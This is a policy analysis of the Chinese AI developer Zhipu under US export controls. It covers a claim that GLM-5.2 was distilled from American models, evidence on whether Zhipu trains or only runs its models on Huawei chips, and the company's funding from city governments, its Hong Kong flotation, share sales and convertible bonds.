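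A lag in months can also be misleading when progress is speeding up. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind on cyber ability, yet Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench was more than two and a half times as high. The difference in ability matters to a customer choosing between two models today, while the number of months matters more to a government that wants to know how much time its controls have gained. Both measures count a model only from its public announcement, and American companies have usually had their models working internally for some time before that.

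Zhipu made all this progress while it was under designation, so the policy did not stop it from building competitive models, though Zhipu might have been faster without it. DeepSeek, which BIS has not designated, trailed by about five months on AISI's short tasks, so these tests show no sign that Zhipu fell behind for lack of chips that DeepSeek could buy.

### The distillation claim

Zhipu could have caught up partly through distillation, which here means training its models on the answers of stronger American ones. Distillation can save a great deal of compute because the stronger model's developer has already done the compute-intensive trial and error.

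Researchers at Graphistry, an American software company, made this accusation in June 2026. They suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Zhipu did not respond to Axios' request for comment. ("Illegal" may be too strong. American developers generally forbid customers to train competing models on their output, so the clearest offence would be a breach of contract.)

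The test results do not settle whether Zhipu distilled GLM-5.2 from American models. CAISI found it weaker than both of its supposed teachers, but a distilled model usually is. Similar answers would not be proof either, since any developer that collects web pages will pick up some text written by American models. Convincing evidence would be something like account records showing that Zhipu collected answers in bulk, which only OpenAI and Anthropic would have.

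Zhipu's report on GLM-5 shows that the company used American models while building an earlier version. For reinforcement learning in mathematics and science, the team kept problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that "stronger teacher models", such as GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve.

In the step that the report describes, Zhipu uses the American models only to filter for problems worth practising on, and GLM-5 then has to find its own solutions. Although the word "teacher" suggests distillation, where it is the usual term for the stronger model, this filtering is a much smaller benefit than copying the American models' answers would be, but still a real one.

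The same report describes a stage called "on-policy cross-stage distillation", in which the teachers are earlier versions of GLM-5 itself, not American models. Its purpose is to restore skills that the model lost in later stages of training.

If Graphistry is right, distillation would partly explain how Zhipu stayed within months of American developers with so little compute. Chip controls would do little to prevent it, since the American models run on chips in American data centres and Zhipu would receive their answers over the internet. Distillation would also leave Zhipu dependent on its rivals, because it would have to wait for them to release each model before learning from it.

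## Running and training GLM models on Chinese chips

Zhipu uses Chinese chips on a large scale to run its models for customers. It is much less clear whether Zhipu also trains its flagship models on Chinese chips. The company has not disclosed which chips it used to train GLM-5, though many articles describe the model as built without any Nvidia hardware.

The designation does not stop Zhipu from buying Huawei's chips, although BIS regards such purchases as likely violations. If Chinese chips could both train and run GLM models well, losing access to American ones would do Zhipu little harm. If they are only good enough for inference, Zhipu can still use them to serve its customers and reserve whatever Nvidia chips it can rent for training.

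### Why inference is easier to move

Training needs far more memory. To answer users, chips have to hold the model's parameters and a working record of each conversation. To train the model, they also need several extra numbers for every parameter: a gradient (the size and direction of the next correction), a more precise copy of the parameter and a running average of past corrections. In a common recipe this comes to about 12 bytes per parameter, compared with half a byte for a parameter compressed to 4 bits. For GLM-5's 744 billion parameters:

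- Training: 744 × 10⁹ × 12 bytes = about 8,900 gigabytes.
- Inference at 4 bits: 744 × 10⁹ × 0.5 bytes = about 370 gigabytes.

Chips used for training must also keep each layer's intermediate results until they have calculated the corrections to the model. *GLM-5* describes moving these results to the servers' ordinary memory and fetching them back just before they are needed.

The links between chips also matter less for inference. If a model fits on one server, a company can double its capacity by adding a second, and the two servers do not have to exchange data as they would in training.

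Number formats are another obstacle. Nvidia's H100 can calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which use some of their bits to record scale and so can represent both very small and fairly large values. The Ascend 910 chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system support 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers (INT8) but have no dedicated FP8 support, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Developers can work around this for inference by converting a finished model to integers once and testing the result. In training, however, many corrections are tiny compared with the parameters they apply to, and evenly spaced integers can round them to zero.

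Software is another difficulty, because most developers have written their programs for Nvidia's CUDA rather than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Inference requires only the forward calculation, from input to output, while training also requires the reverse calculation that produces the gradients. Small numerical differences that a user would never notice can also ruin a training run, as Zhipu found when slightly inconsistent software made GLM-5's reinforcement learning collapse.

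Finally, chip failures can disrupt training more than inference. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 2,000 will have a failure about every 22 hours (5 × 8,760 hours ÷ 2,000). If the chips failed three times as often, that would drop to about seven hours. A failure during training can stop the whole job until the software removes the faulty machine and reloads the last saved version of the model, while a failure during inference affects only one server's users, whose requests a router can send elsewhere.

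Reinforcement learning uses inference to generate attempts at a task and training to learn from them. Zhipu could in principle generate the attempts on Chinese chips and train the model on Nvidia chips. But the two kinds of chip would produce slightly different results, which would add to the mismatch between inference and training that Zhipu already has to correct for.

### The record, model by model

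In the table, "company claim" means that the evidence comes from Zhipu or its chip partners.

| Model | Chinese chips | Use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, August 2025 | Huawei Ascend | Inference, with fine-tuning planned | Company claim |
| GLM-4.6, September 2025 | Cambricon, Moore Threads | Inference | Company claim |
| GLM-Image, January 2026 | Huawei Ascend | Training | Company claim |
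| GLM-5, February 2026 | Seven makers | Inference | Company claim, with public instructions for Ascend |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | Undisclosed | Training | Unconfirmed reports of Huawei chips |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Huawei Ascend | Training | Second-hand report of a company claim |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, August 2026 | Makers not named by Zhipu | Inference | Company claim, with public instructions for Ascend |

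Zhipu announced in August 2025 that its models worked with Ascend chips. It also said it would use CANN to fine-tune GLM models on Huawei's cloud, according to Tech Wire Asia. Fine-tuning is a form of training, but it starts from an already trained model and usually takes less time.

Zhipu said that GLM-4.6 was the first model to combine 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) and 4-bit integers (Int4) on Cambricon's chips. Int4 saves memory, and FP8 preserves more detail where it is needed. Zhipu also said that the model ran on Moore Threads' chips in FP8 without conversion to another format.

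Zhipu claimed support for chips from many more Chinese makers with GLM-5. At the model's release, Caixin Global (2026) reported "deep inference adaptation" with Huawei, Moore Threads and Cambricon. Zhipu's technical report adds Hygon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. The *GLM-5* model card links to instructions for running the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, so an outsider with the hardware can test that part of the claim.

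Much of this work should carry over to later models. GLM-5.1 appears to share GLM-5's architecture, according to SemiAnalysis, in which case the same low-level software can run both. GLM-5.3-Flash is a different size, but vLLM, an open-source project for running models, covers two generations of Huawei servers in its guide *GLM5.3 Flash*. Support for Huawei's newer 950DT products is still experimental. Zhipu did not name its suppliers for GLM-5.3-Flash, but Cambricon and Moore Threads both announced support for it on the day of release, according to *Zhipu AI shares jump*, a report from the Mexican university news service Observatorio Global UDLAP.

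### GLM-Image

The clearest claim of training on Chinese hardware concerns GLM-Image, an image generator with 16 billion parameters. A 9-billion-parameter language model plans the picture, and a 7-billion-parameter decoder draws it. Zhipu calls GLM-Image the first open image model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens" to teach AI the difference* suggests that it was probably trained on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 machines.

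Nobody outside Zhipu and its partners seems to have verified that GLM-Image was trained entirely on Chinese chips, but the claim is easy to believe. The model has about 2% as many parameters as GLM-5, so memory, links between chips and failures are all much smaller problems. "Entirely" may be an overstatement, though, because Zhipu based the planning module on its older GLM-4 language model. If the module started from GLM-4's parameters, some of what GLM-Image learned came from an earlier training run, possibly on other chips.

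### The claim that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on Huawei chips

It is not clear who first made this claim. One early version is on *GLM-5*, an apparently unofficial website. According to the site, Zhipu trained the model entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building models. The site also lists 745 billion parameters, 44 billion of them active, and describes the weights as not yet released.

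The 44 billion figure helps trace how the claim spread, because Zhipu's own figure is 40 billion. *Zhipu AI Launches GLM-5*, an entry on the aggregator Feedbagel, carries text from glm5.net with the same wrong figure. A blog post of 22 February 2026, also titled *GLM-5*, repeats the figure and the MindSpore claim, and adds that Zhipu used 100,000 Ascend 910B chips. These pages probably copy one another or a common text that predated the release.

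Others attributed the training claim to a better source, Reuters. An article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also titled *GLM-5*, does this, though it has the right parameter counts. Reuters wrote on 11 February that Zhipu had developed the model "using domestically manufactured chips for inference". The sentence is confusing because "developed using" suggests training, but it mentions only inference. Reuters took it from a Zhipu statement that listed several chip makers, which makes much more sense as a list of companies whose chips can run the model.

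Machine Herald (2026), a news site, warned on 16 February that nobody had independently verified the claim that GLM-5 was trained on Huawei chips. Digital Applied, a technology site, points out that Zhipu announced it had trained GLM-Image on Huawei's Ascend chips but made no such announcement for GLM-5. The lack of an announcement is fairly strong evidence against the claim, because training a model of GLM-5's size on Huawei chips would have been a much greater achievement, and Zhipu had every reason to mention it after publicising the smaller one.

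The training sections of Zhipu's technical report do not name a chip, but they contain several clues:

- For reinforcement learning, Zhipu used a function called torch.topk in its training software. The function belongs to the PyTorch toolkit, not to MindSpore.
- Zhipu compared this function with a version written for CUDA, which suggests that it had Nvidia chips to run the comparison on.
- It generated practice attempts in FP8, for which the Ascend 910 has no dedicated support.

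None of these clues is conclusive. PyTorch can run on Ascend chips, and some other Chinese chips support FP8 or can run converted CUDA programs. The report also does not specify what Zhipu used for pre-training, which may have been different. But the clues are hard to reconcile with the popular account that Zhipu used only Huawei chips and MindSpore. Zhipu probably used Nvidia chips for at least some of the reinforcement learning.

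The 100,000-chip figure also looks odd. *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026), a technical paper on Ascend software, gives the 910B a peak speed of 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 chips would finish GLM-5's main training run, about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in eight days, and about 7,700 could do it in 100 days. The number of chips needed would therefore not have ruled out training on Ascend, but a developer with 100,000 of them could have trained a much larger model.

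The same claim was made about GLM-5.2 in June 2026. This time the South Korean outlet Digital Today, relaying a report by the cryptocurrency news site Decrypt, attributed it to Zhipu itself. The attribution would be more significant if Zhipu published details. Even then, "trained" might refer only to the later stages of training. GLM-5.2 has the same number of parameters as GLM-5, and Zhipu could have built it from a base model it had pre-trained on other chips.

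### Fitting GLM-5 onto one Huawei server

The technical report gives much more detail about inference. Zhipu used quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, to fit GLM-5 on a single Huawei Atlas 800T A3 server. Its "W4A8" scheme uses 4 bits for weights (parameters) and 8 for activations, the intermediate values the model calculates as it runs.

A simple form of 4-bit quantisation takes a group of parameters, finds the largest and divides it by 7 to get a scale. It then divides every parameter by the scale and rounds to a whole number between −7 and 7. In this invented group the largest value is 0.70, ignoring the sign, so the scale is 0.1:

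| Original parameter | Stored number | Restored parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4 | 0.4 |
| −0.13 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.7 |

The errors are small, but a single outlier would make them larger. If the last value were −7.0, the scale would be 1 and the other three parameters would all round to zero. Zhipu used a method called QuaRot, which mathematically rotates the values so that none is so extreme.

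Zhipu also compressed the experts to 4 bits, since they contain most of the parameters, and used 8 bits for the attention layers and other standard blocks. Developers can leave particularly sensitive parts at higher precision, according to an account of the method on the brokerage Futu's news service. One example is the gates that choose between experts, where a small error could send a token to the wrong expert.

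Compressing a model's parameters does not always make it run faster on the Ascend 910B. The chip has "cube" cores for multiplying large blocks of numbers and slower "vector" cores for jobs such as converting between formats. If the vector cores have to expand compressed parameters before the cube cores can use them, the conversion can become the bottleneck. *Multi-Scale Dequant* tries to solve this problem.

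Zhipu also wrote fused kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on the chip, and it normally reads its input from memory and writes its result back. Zhipu combined 13 steps that prepare data for attention into one kernel, so intermediate results stay close to the processor instead of returning to memory between steps, and the cube and vector cores can work at the same time. Another kernel scores the earlier tokens and selects the most relevant ones in a single operation.

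The report does not give the speed-up from each change. It claims that one Chinese server performs about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters" and cuts the cost of processing long texts by 50%. The comparison is hard to interpret. Two H100s together have 160 gigabytes of memory, less than half of what GLM-5 needs even at 4 bits, so Zhipu may have meant two servers. If it meant two newer GPUs, matching them with a whole server of Huawei chips would be unimpressive.

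In its accounts for 2025, Knowledge Atlas Technology credits sparse attention with a 50% cut in deployment costs. Sparse attention reduces the computation needed on any chip, including Nvidia's, so the 50% saving may not come from the Chinese chips.

### Whether Chinese chips match Nvidia's for inference

Zhipu has made increasingly strong claims about how well its models run on Chinese chips. When it released GLM-5, it promised only "reasonable throughput", according to The Decoder. In its 2025 accounts, published soon afterwards, it described inference on Chinese chips as comparable in efficiency to "international top-tier chips". In August 2026 it claimed that new software had tripled GLM-5.3-Flash's serving performance and brought hardware efficiency level with mainstream Nvidia chips.

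The software improvement is plausible. Reading a prompt mainly requires fast calculation, while writing an answer mainly requires fast memory. Zhipu assigns these jobs to separate groups of chips, so one user's long prompt does not delay another user's answer. But Alderson points out in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* that Zhipu did not publish figures for throughput or power, or name a chip maker. "Hardware efficiency" could also mean the share of a chip's maximum speed that the software achieves. A slow chip can match a fast one on that measure and still do much less work in the same time.

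On paper, the Ascend 910B has about a quarter of the H100's peak 16-bit speed. Alderson puts the current Ascend at about 60% of an H100. That figure is probably higher because Huawei's newer chips combine two processors in one package. Neither figure comes from a test of GLM.

Some arithmetic on the GLM-5.3-Flash preview gives a rough check. GMagazine, a technology site, reports Zhipu's statement that the whole preview ran on Chinese chips. If all 100,000 of Zhipu's Chinese chips worked on the 62 trillion tokens that users put through it in six days:

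- Tokens per chip: 62 × 10¹² ÷ 518,400 seconds ÷ 100,000 = about 1,200 a second.
- Operations per chip: 2 × (18 × 10⁹) × 1,200 = 4.3 × 10¹³ a second, or 17% of the 910B's 16-bit peak.

The true workload was probably lower because computation on repeated text was reused. Zhipu's account is therefore believable, but it could be true even if the chips were not as good as Nvidia's. A company can serve the same number of users with weaker chips if it has enough of them.

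Individual users may notice the difference. GMagazine calls the model slow, citing Artificial Analysis's measurement of 48.7 tokens a second on Zhipu's own service. Speed also depends on how many customers share each machine, so the compute shortage may slow the model as much as the chips do.

The best independent evidence on the practical difficulties is *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of a Huawei system with 16 Ascend 910 cards. The researchers ran a large mixture-of-experts language model and a model that handles both images and text. Both worked correctly only after the team made twelve changes to the source code and switched off several features meant to improve speed. They also had to write extra software to handle recurring device faults. They concluded that the hardware was capable and that the main difficulty was the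 engineering needed to make it reliable.

Zhipu should do better than a team starting from scratch because it has engineers for this work and help from the chip makers, but a smaller customer that downloads GLM may not. Weak software can hold back even established American chips. In SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*, running GLM-5.3 at 150 tokens a second per user cost up to five times as much on AMD's chips as on Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis calculated that AMD would still be more expensive at that speed even if it gave its chips away.

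### The supply of Chinese chips

Zhipu's 100,000 chips would match about 26,000 H100s in peak speed if they were all Ascend 910Bs. That is a large fleet for a company of its size, but its plans seem to require several times as many chips. Bloomberg, citing an insider, reported that a one-gigawatt Zhipu data centre in China had partly begun operating, according to the trade publication All About Industries. At least 10,000 Chinese chips were already in place, and filling the site would take hundreds of thousands.

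Money and chip production both limit Zhipu. The equipment on its balance sheet is worth far too little for a data centre of this size, so another company probably owns most of it. The country-wide controls limit production because they also restrict the chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory that Huawei and its Chinese competitors need. Zhipu also competes for their chips with every other Chinese developer that cannot get enough from Nvidia.

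## Money from city governments and the stock market

Zhipu has found money much easier to get than chips. Between its designation in January 2025 and the end of November 2026, it raised about 67 billion yuan, or roughly $10 billion. City governments supplied most of the first 2.5 billion yuan, and stock-market and bond investors supplied the money raised after that. Zhipu may have to repay about 20 billion yuan of the total in 2027.

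### The city money of 2025

In May 2025 Zhipu completed its last private funding round, which it had opened the previous December. Investors put in 2.455 billion yuan during 2025, and about 1.95 billion of that came from city and district governments through their investment funds.

| City | Investor | Amount (million yuan) | Zhipu companies in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | Hangzhou Chengtou Industrial Fund | 350 | Hangzhou Knowledge Atlas |
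| Hangzhou | Shangcheng Linghang | 100 | As above |
| Zhuhai | Zhuhai Huafa | 500 | Zhuhai Knowledge Future, Zhuhai Knowledge Linghang |
| Chengdu | High-tech Orinno | 300 | Chengdu Knowledge Atlas |
| Shanghai | Zhihui Linghang | 500 | Shanghai Knowledge Huanyu |
| Beijing | Beijing's municipal AI fund | 200 | Headquarters and several subsidiaries |

(Shangcheng is a district of Hangzhou, so the table counts Shangcheng Linghang as city money, though its ownership is less clear than that of the others.)

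After the designation, Zhuhai was the first city to agree to fund Zhipu. On 26 January 2025, ten days after the designation took effect, the city's fund agreed to lend the company 100 million yuan through a convertible note, a loan that later turns into shares. It agreed to lend another 400 million on 17 March. Both notes became shares on 29 May, and together they make up the 500 million yuan in the table.

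The other 505 million yuan came from investors such as Legend Capital, a Chinese venture firm that had backed Zhipu for years, and the venture arm of the computer maker Lenovo.

### State money before the designation

City governments were investing on the same scale before the designation. In November 2024, Beijing's AI fund put in 200 million yuan. In December, funds belonging to the Beijing districts of Haidian and Daxing added 500 million and 300 million. A fund in neighbouring Tianjin invested 950 million, about two thirds of it from companies controlled by the Wuqing district government. These investments total 1,950 million yuan in two months, the same amount as the city money of 2025. The totals match by coincidence, and would differ if they included smaller holdings with state money in them, such as the national social security fund's.

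The price is also informative. Allowing for a later share split, the city funds paid 60.52 yuan a share in December 2024, and the city funds of 2025 paid exactly the same. Companies often fix the price when they open a round, but the later investors knew about the designation and could have demanded a discount. They evidently didn't think it had made Zhipu worth less, or they cared more about other things than about the price. (In August 2025 several older shareholders sold shares for about 20% less. Older shares often have weaker protections than new ones, so this is poor evidence that investors had become worried.)

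Ant Group invested 400 million yuan in Zhipu in November 2024, but neither Ant nor Zhipu's other private backers Tencent and Meituan took part in the round that began in December, the month before the designation. The state was therefore not replacing investors scared away by the designation.

The designation may still have led a wider range of cities to invest. The government investors of late 2024 were mainly in Beijing and Tianjin, while those of 2025 were spread across the country. An American blacklisting could have made Zhipu look nationally important. But DeepSeek's sudden success in early 2025 could equally have made city officials want an AI company of their own, though Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) describes that success as a blow to Zhipu and its competitors. The timing fits both explanations. Some of the 2025 deals, especially Zhuhai's first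 loan, may also have been under discussion before the designation.

By the time Zhipu went public, the city funds had supplied about 3.9 billion of the 8.4 billion yuan it had raised privately, or 47%. 陳 (2026), in *全球大模型第一股來了！智譜港股上市首日飆漲近12% 同日宣布新一代模型GLM-5即將面世*, describes Zhipu's capital as mainly state money, which is nearly true of the private funding but not of the ownership. City funds held only about 15% of the shares after the IPO, less than half the founders' group's stake, because they had invested late and paid far more per share than the early backers.

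### What the cities got

The cities' money bought shares that have risen sharply in value. Zhuhai paid 500 million yuan for about 8.3 million shares. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) gives a price of HK$1,230 a share on 1 September 2026, at which Zhuhai's stake was worth about HK$10 billion, some 17 times what it had paid. The gain is only on paper, because Chinese law bars all pre-flotation shareholders from selling until January 2027.

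Some of the governments also seem to have got a local company. Zhipu set up Tianjin Knowledge Atlas in October 2024 with a registered capital of 950 million yuan, the same amount the Tianjin fund invested two months later. Another subsidiary, Beijing Knowledge Xingyao, has a registered capital of 300 million yuan, which matches Daxing's investment. Zhipu apparently promised to use the money in the district it came from, which would bring jobs to the area and tax revenue to its government.

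It is harder to tell whether the cities that invested in 2025 made similar bargains. Zhipu was present in Hangzhou and Shanghai before their funds invested, since BIS had already designated Zhipu companies with addresses in both cities. BIS named no Zhipu company in Zhuhai or Chengdu, and Zhipu may have set up its subsidiaries there as part of the deals.

According to NDTV Profit's *China’s OpenAI Rival Zhipu Debuts In HK After $558 Million IPO*, government backing also helped Zhipu win contracts from state-owned enterprises, which prefer to build their own AI systems rather than use a public cloud service. It is unclear how far particular contracts or computing centres were part of the city investments.

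### The turn to Hong Kong

Zhipu first prepared to list its shares in mainland China. It became a joint-stock company in March 2025, a necessary step, and began formal preparations in April. On 30 June it applied to the Hong Kong stock exchange instead.

Zhipu could not meet the Hong Kong exchange's ordinary financial tests, but Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules lets "specialist technology" companies list on the strength of their expected market value and their research. The mainland route was less certain for a developer with small sales and huge losses. Shen (2026) reported in *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* that the Shanghai exchange clarified its rules for promising AI companies without "a certain scale of revenue" only in June 2026.

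Zhipu's private investors had the right to make the company buy back their shares. They gave this up so that Zhipu could apply to list in Hong Kong, but the right would return if the exchange rejected the application or if Zhipu failed to list within twelve months. The company had already spent 58% of the money it had raised from them, so it could not have repaid everyone.

### The offer at HK$116.20

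Zhipu's share offer opened on 30 December 2025. The company sold 37.4 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, which raised HK$4.3 billion (about $560 million) and valued the company at about HK$51 billion, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the underwriters.

The HK$4.3 billion figure leaves out the over-allotment option, which lets the banks sell up to 15% more shares if demand is strong. Lee (2026), in *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*, puts the net proceeds of the same flotation at about HK$4.9 billion. This is more than the basic offer could have raised, so the banks must have used the option.

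Cornerstone investors took most of the basic offer. These are institutions that commit to buying a fixed amount before the public offer opens, and in return the company guarantees them their shares. There were eleven of them, and Caixin reports that they took nearly 70% of the shares. Their commitments came to about HK$3 billion, according to Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Hong Kong IPO With HK$3 Billion in Cornerstone Commitments* (2025). The best-known names were:

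- JSC International Investment Fund;
- Taikang Life, a Chinese insurer;
- GF Fund Management, a Chinese fund manager;
- Shanghai Gaoyi, another Chinese asset manager (Pandaily calls it "Hillhouse High Yield", which seems to be a mistranslation).

Small investors in Hong Kong ordered 1,159 times as many shares as Zhipu had set aside for them, but their part of the offer was only 5% of the total, and people tend to order far more than they expect to get. The international part is a better guide to demand, and institutions ordered 15 times the shares available there.

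Zhipu told these investors before the offer that it was on the Entity List, that the designation restricted what it could buy, and that it had introduced export-control checks across the group. The designation did not deter enough investors to affect the offer.

Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. They opened at HK$120, according to Qiming Venture Partners' *China's AGI Pioneer and Leader Z.ai Listed on Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2026), and by midday they were at HK$129.80, almost 12% above the offer price. Zhipu is also a tenant of Cyberport, the city's technology park. In Cyberport's *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026), Zhipu's chairman thanked the park and the Hong Kong government for their support.

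### Why US investors could not take part

Zhipu's offer terms excluded US investors. Three sets of American rules bear on this, and it is easy to confuse them.

US securities law requires a company to register shares before offering them to the American public. Zhipu used Regulation S, an exemption for sales made outside the US. Many foreign companies use it and often add a private sale to large American institutions, but Zhipu's terms ruled out any sale to US investors, even those outside the US.

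The Treasury's outbound-investment rule is the likely reason for this stricter ban. Since 2 January 2025, it has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. For general AI models, the restriction depends on training compute. Americans must notify the Treasury if they invest in a developer whose model took more than 10²³ operations to train, and they may not invest if it took more than 10²⁵.

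The Entity List itself restricts only exports. But under the Treasury rule, an investment that would otherwise require only a notification is forbidden if the Chinese company is on the list.

This made a real difference to Zhipu. By the usual rule of thumb, GLM-4.5, its largest model with published training figures at the time of the offer, took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That falls between the two thresholds:

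| | Developer not on the Entity List | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations | American investor must notify the Treasury | Investment forbidden |
| Model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Investment forbidden | Investment forbidden |

The estimate leaves out some later training, and the Treasury also prohibits investment in AI meant for military use, so the ban might have applied to Zhipu even without the designation. Based on the published figures, though, the designation changed a filing requirement into a prohibition, which is its clearest effect on Zhipu's access to capital.

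The Treasury rule makes an exception for shares that already trade on a stock exchange, provided the buyer gets no more than the ordinary rights of a small shareholder. It therefore generally allowed Americans to buy Zhipu's shares in Hong Kong once trading began. Buyers in the initial public offering could not safely rely on the exception, because they committed money before the shares traded.

Losing these investors did Zhipu little harm in January 2026, when investors ordered 15 times as many shares as were available in the international offer. The loss might matter more in a weak market, or if Zhipu wanted an American company as a strategic partner.

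### From HK$51 billion to HK$1 trillion

Zhipu's market value rose twentyfold in less than six months:

| Date in 2026 | Share price (HK$) | Market value (HK$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January, offer price | 116.20 | 51 |
| 8 January, opening price | 120 | 53 |
| Peak before June | 1,291 | More than 570 |
| 18 June | 2,094 | More than 930 |
| 22 June | — | More than 1,000 |
| 1 September | 1,230 | About 570 |

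The last rise in Zhipu's market value followed the release of GLM-5.2. The shares rose 12.6% that day and another 26.1% the next day, according to Caixin's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026). Feng (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* that the company's market value passed HK$1 trillion four days later.

These values are less reliable than they look because only 11.7 million shares, or 2.7% of the company, were free of restrictions on selling at the flotation. When many people want so few shares, modest buying can raise the price a lot, and that price is then used to value the restricted shares too. Even before GLM-5.2, Lee put the company's value at 769 times its sales.

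The high price was still useful to Zhipu, because it could sell new shares at something close to it.

### The Shanghai plan

In June 2026, five months after going public, Zhipu announced that it would also seek a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. It planned to issue between 9.1 million and 38.8 million new shares, or 2% to 8% of its capital, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board* (2026). Lee reports that the company hoped to raise up to 15 billion yuan, including 12 billion to develop foundation models.

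Lee notes that Zhipu still had HK$2.84 billion of the flotation money on 29 May and concludes that competition and long-term planning drove the new listing more than immediate need did. This may understate the need for cash. Zhipu had spent about HK$2.06 billion in under five months, and at that rate the rest would have run out around the end of the year. A listing takes many months, so it was sensible to start early.

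The Chinese government has its own reasons to welcome the plan. Lockett argues in *China’s Star IPOs are carrot to Beijing’s stick* that the government wants attractive technology companies to list at home so that Chinese savers have less reason to move money abroad.

By 18 June Zhipu had passed the official check at the end of "tutoring", the stage in which a bank prepares a company for a mainland listing. It had not sold any Shanghai shares by 30 November, so it had not yet raised the planned 15 billion yuan. Its monthly return to the Hong Kong exchange, *智谱:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), records only Hong Kong shares and unlisted ones.

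### The July share sale and the September financing

Without waiting to list in Shanghai, Zhipu offered 19.8 million new shares to investors in Hong Kong on 8 July. The price was HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 each, a discount of 7% to 13% on that day's closing price, according to The Standard (2026). Zhipu wanted to raise about $4 billion, and by the end of August it had received about 27 billion yuan from the sale. This was more than six times as much as it raised in its flotation, from fewer than half as many shares.

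In September Zhipu raised about $5 billion more. According to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026), about $2 billion came from new shares and $3 billion from convertible bonds. These bonds are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a fixed price.

The monthly return makes it possible to check that the July and September share sales were separate. Zhipu had 215.7 million Hong Kong shares after the basic flotation and 263.1 million at the end of November, an increase of 47.4 million:

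- the over-allotment option accounts for about 5.6 million;
- the July sale accounts for 19.8 million;
- the remaining 21.9 million or so must be almost entirely the September sale.

Dividing $2 billion by 21.9 million shares gives a price of about HK$715 per share, far below the HK$1,230 at the start of that month. The bonds' conversion price of HK$892.50 fits this estimate well, because it is about 25% higher, an ordinary premium for a bond of this kind.

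The bonds have a face value of 20.14 billion yuan, pay no interest and fall due in 2027. The lenders will probably take shares instead of repayment if Zhipu's shares trade well above HK$892.50 by then. If the shares stay below that price, the lenders will want their money back. Zhipu could probably repay them out of the July money, but then it could not spend that money on compute.

### How long the money would last

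Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan on R&D in 2025. The table shows how many years of spending at that rate each raise would cover. The figures for the flotation and the September shares are approximate because they depend on exchange rates.

| Raise | Status | Billion yuan | Years of 2025 R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| City funds, 2025 | Completed | 1.95 | 0.6 |
| Other private investors, 2025 | Completed | 0.5 | 0.2 |
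| Hong Kong flotation, January 2026 | Completed | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Share sale, July 2026 | Completed | 27 | 8.5 |
| New shares, September 2026 | Completed | 13.4 | 4.2 |
| Convertible bonds, September 2026 | Completed, may need repaying | 20.1 | 6.3 |
| **All completed raises** | | **67.3** | **21.2** |
| Shanghai listing | Not completed | Up to 15 | Up to 4.7 |

The money from city governments looks small compared with the rest, but it came when Zhipu had few other sources. Without it, the company might not have been in good financial condition when it went public.

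Twenty-one years is far too long an estimate, because a developer has to spend more every year to keep up. If Zhipu doubled its R&D spending annually from the 2025 level, it would spend 6.4 billion yuan in 2026, 12.7 billion in 2027 and 25.4 billion in 2028, or 44.5 billion in all. The flotation and the two share sales raised 44.7 billion, so almost all of that money would be gone by the end of 2028, leaving aside revenue and the cost of serving customers.

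Zhipu's spending has not grown that fast so far. Its R&D expense in the first half of 2026 was 34% higher than a year earlier. Zhipu did not yet have the July money, and the shortage of compute may also have limited how much it could usefully spend.

### What money can buy when chips are scarce

Zhipu told investors that it would spend the September money on new GLM models, computing resources, and adapting its models to Chinese chips, among other things. Some of these plans depend much less on the chip supply than others. Engineers can make a model run faster on the chips Zhipu already has, and better training data can improve a model without a larger training run.

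A rich developer can also make up for weaker chips by renting more of them and paying for the extra electricity and programming. It can reserve capacity too, and Zhipu's advance payments to suppliers suggest that the company has begun to do so.

When chips are scarce, extra money mostly determines who gets them. Suppose, for illustration, that an installed Chinese chip costs 200,000 yuan. The July money would buy 135,000 of them, more than the roughly 100,000 Zhipu was already using. But if chip makers could deliver only 50,000 to Zhipu in a year, it would have 17 billion yuan left after spending 10 billion. It could offer more per chip to get some of its rivals' share, but the factories would not make any more chips that year. Higher prices encourage chip makers to expand, but this takes years, and US export controls slow it further.

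Stock-market investors seem to have understood that chips were in short supply. NDTV Profit noted that Zhipu was worth less at its offer price than Biren, Moore Threads or MetaX, three Chinese chip designers that had recently gone public.

Zhipu cannot get an export licence however much money it has, but a rival that is not on the Entity List may be able to import H200 chips if the US government receives its 25% fee.

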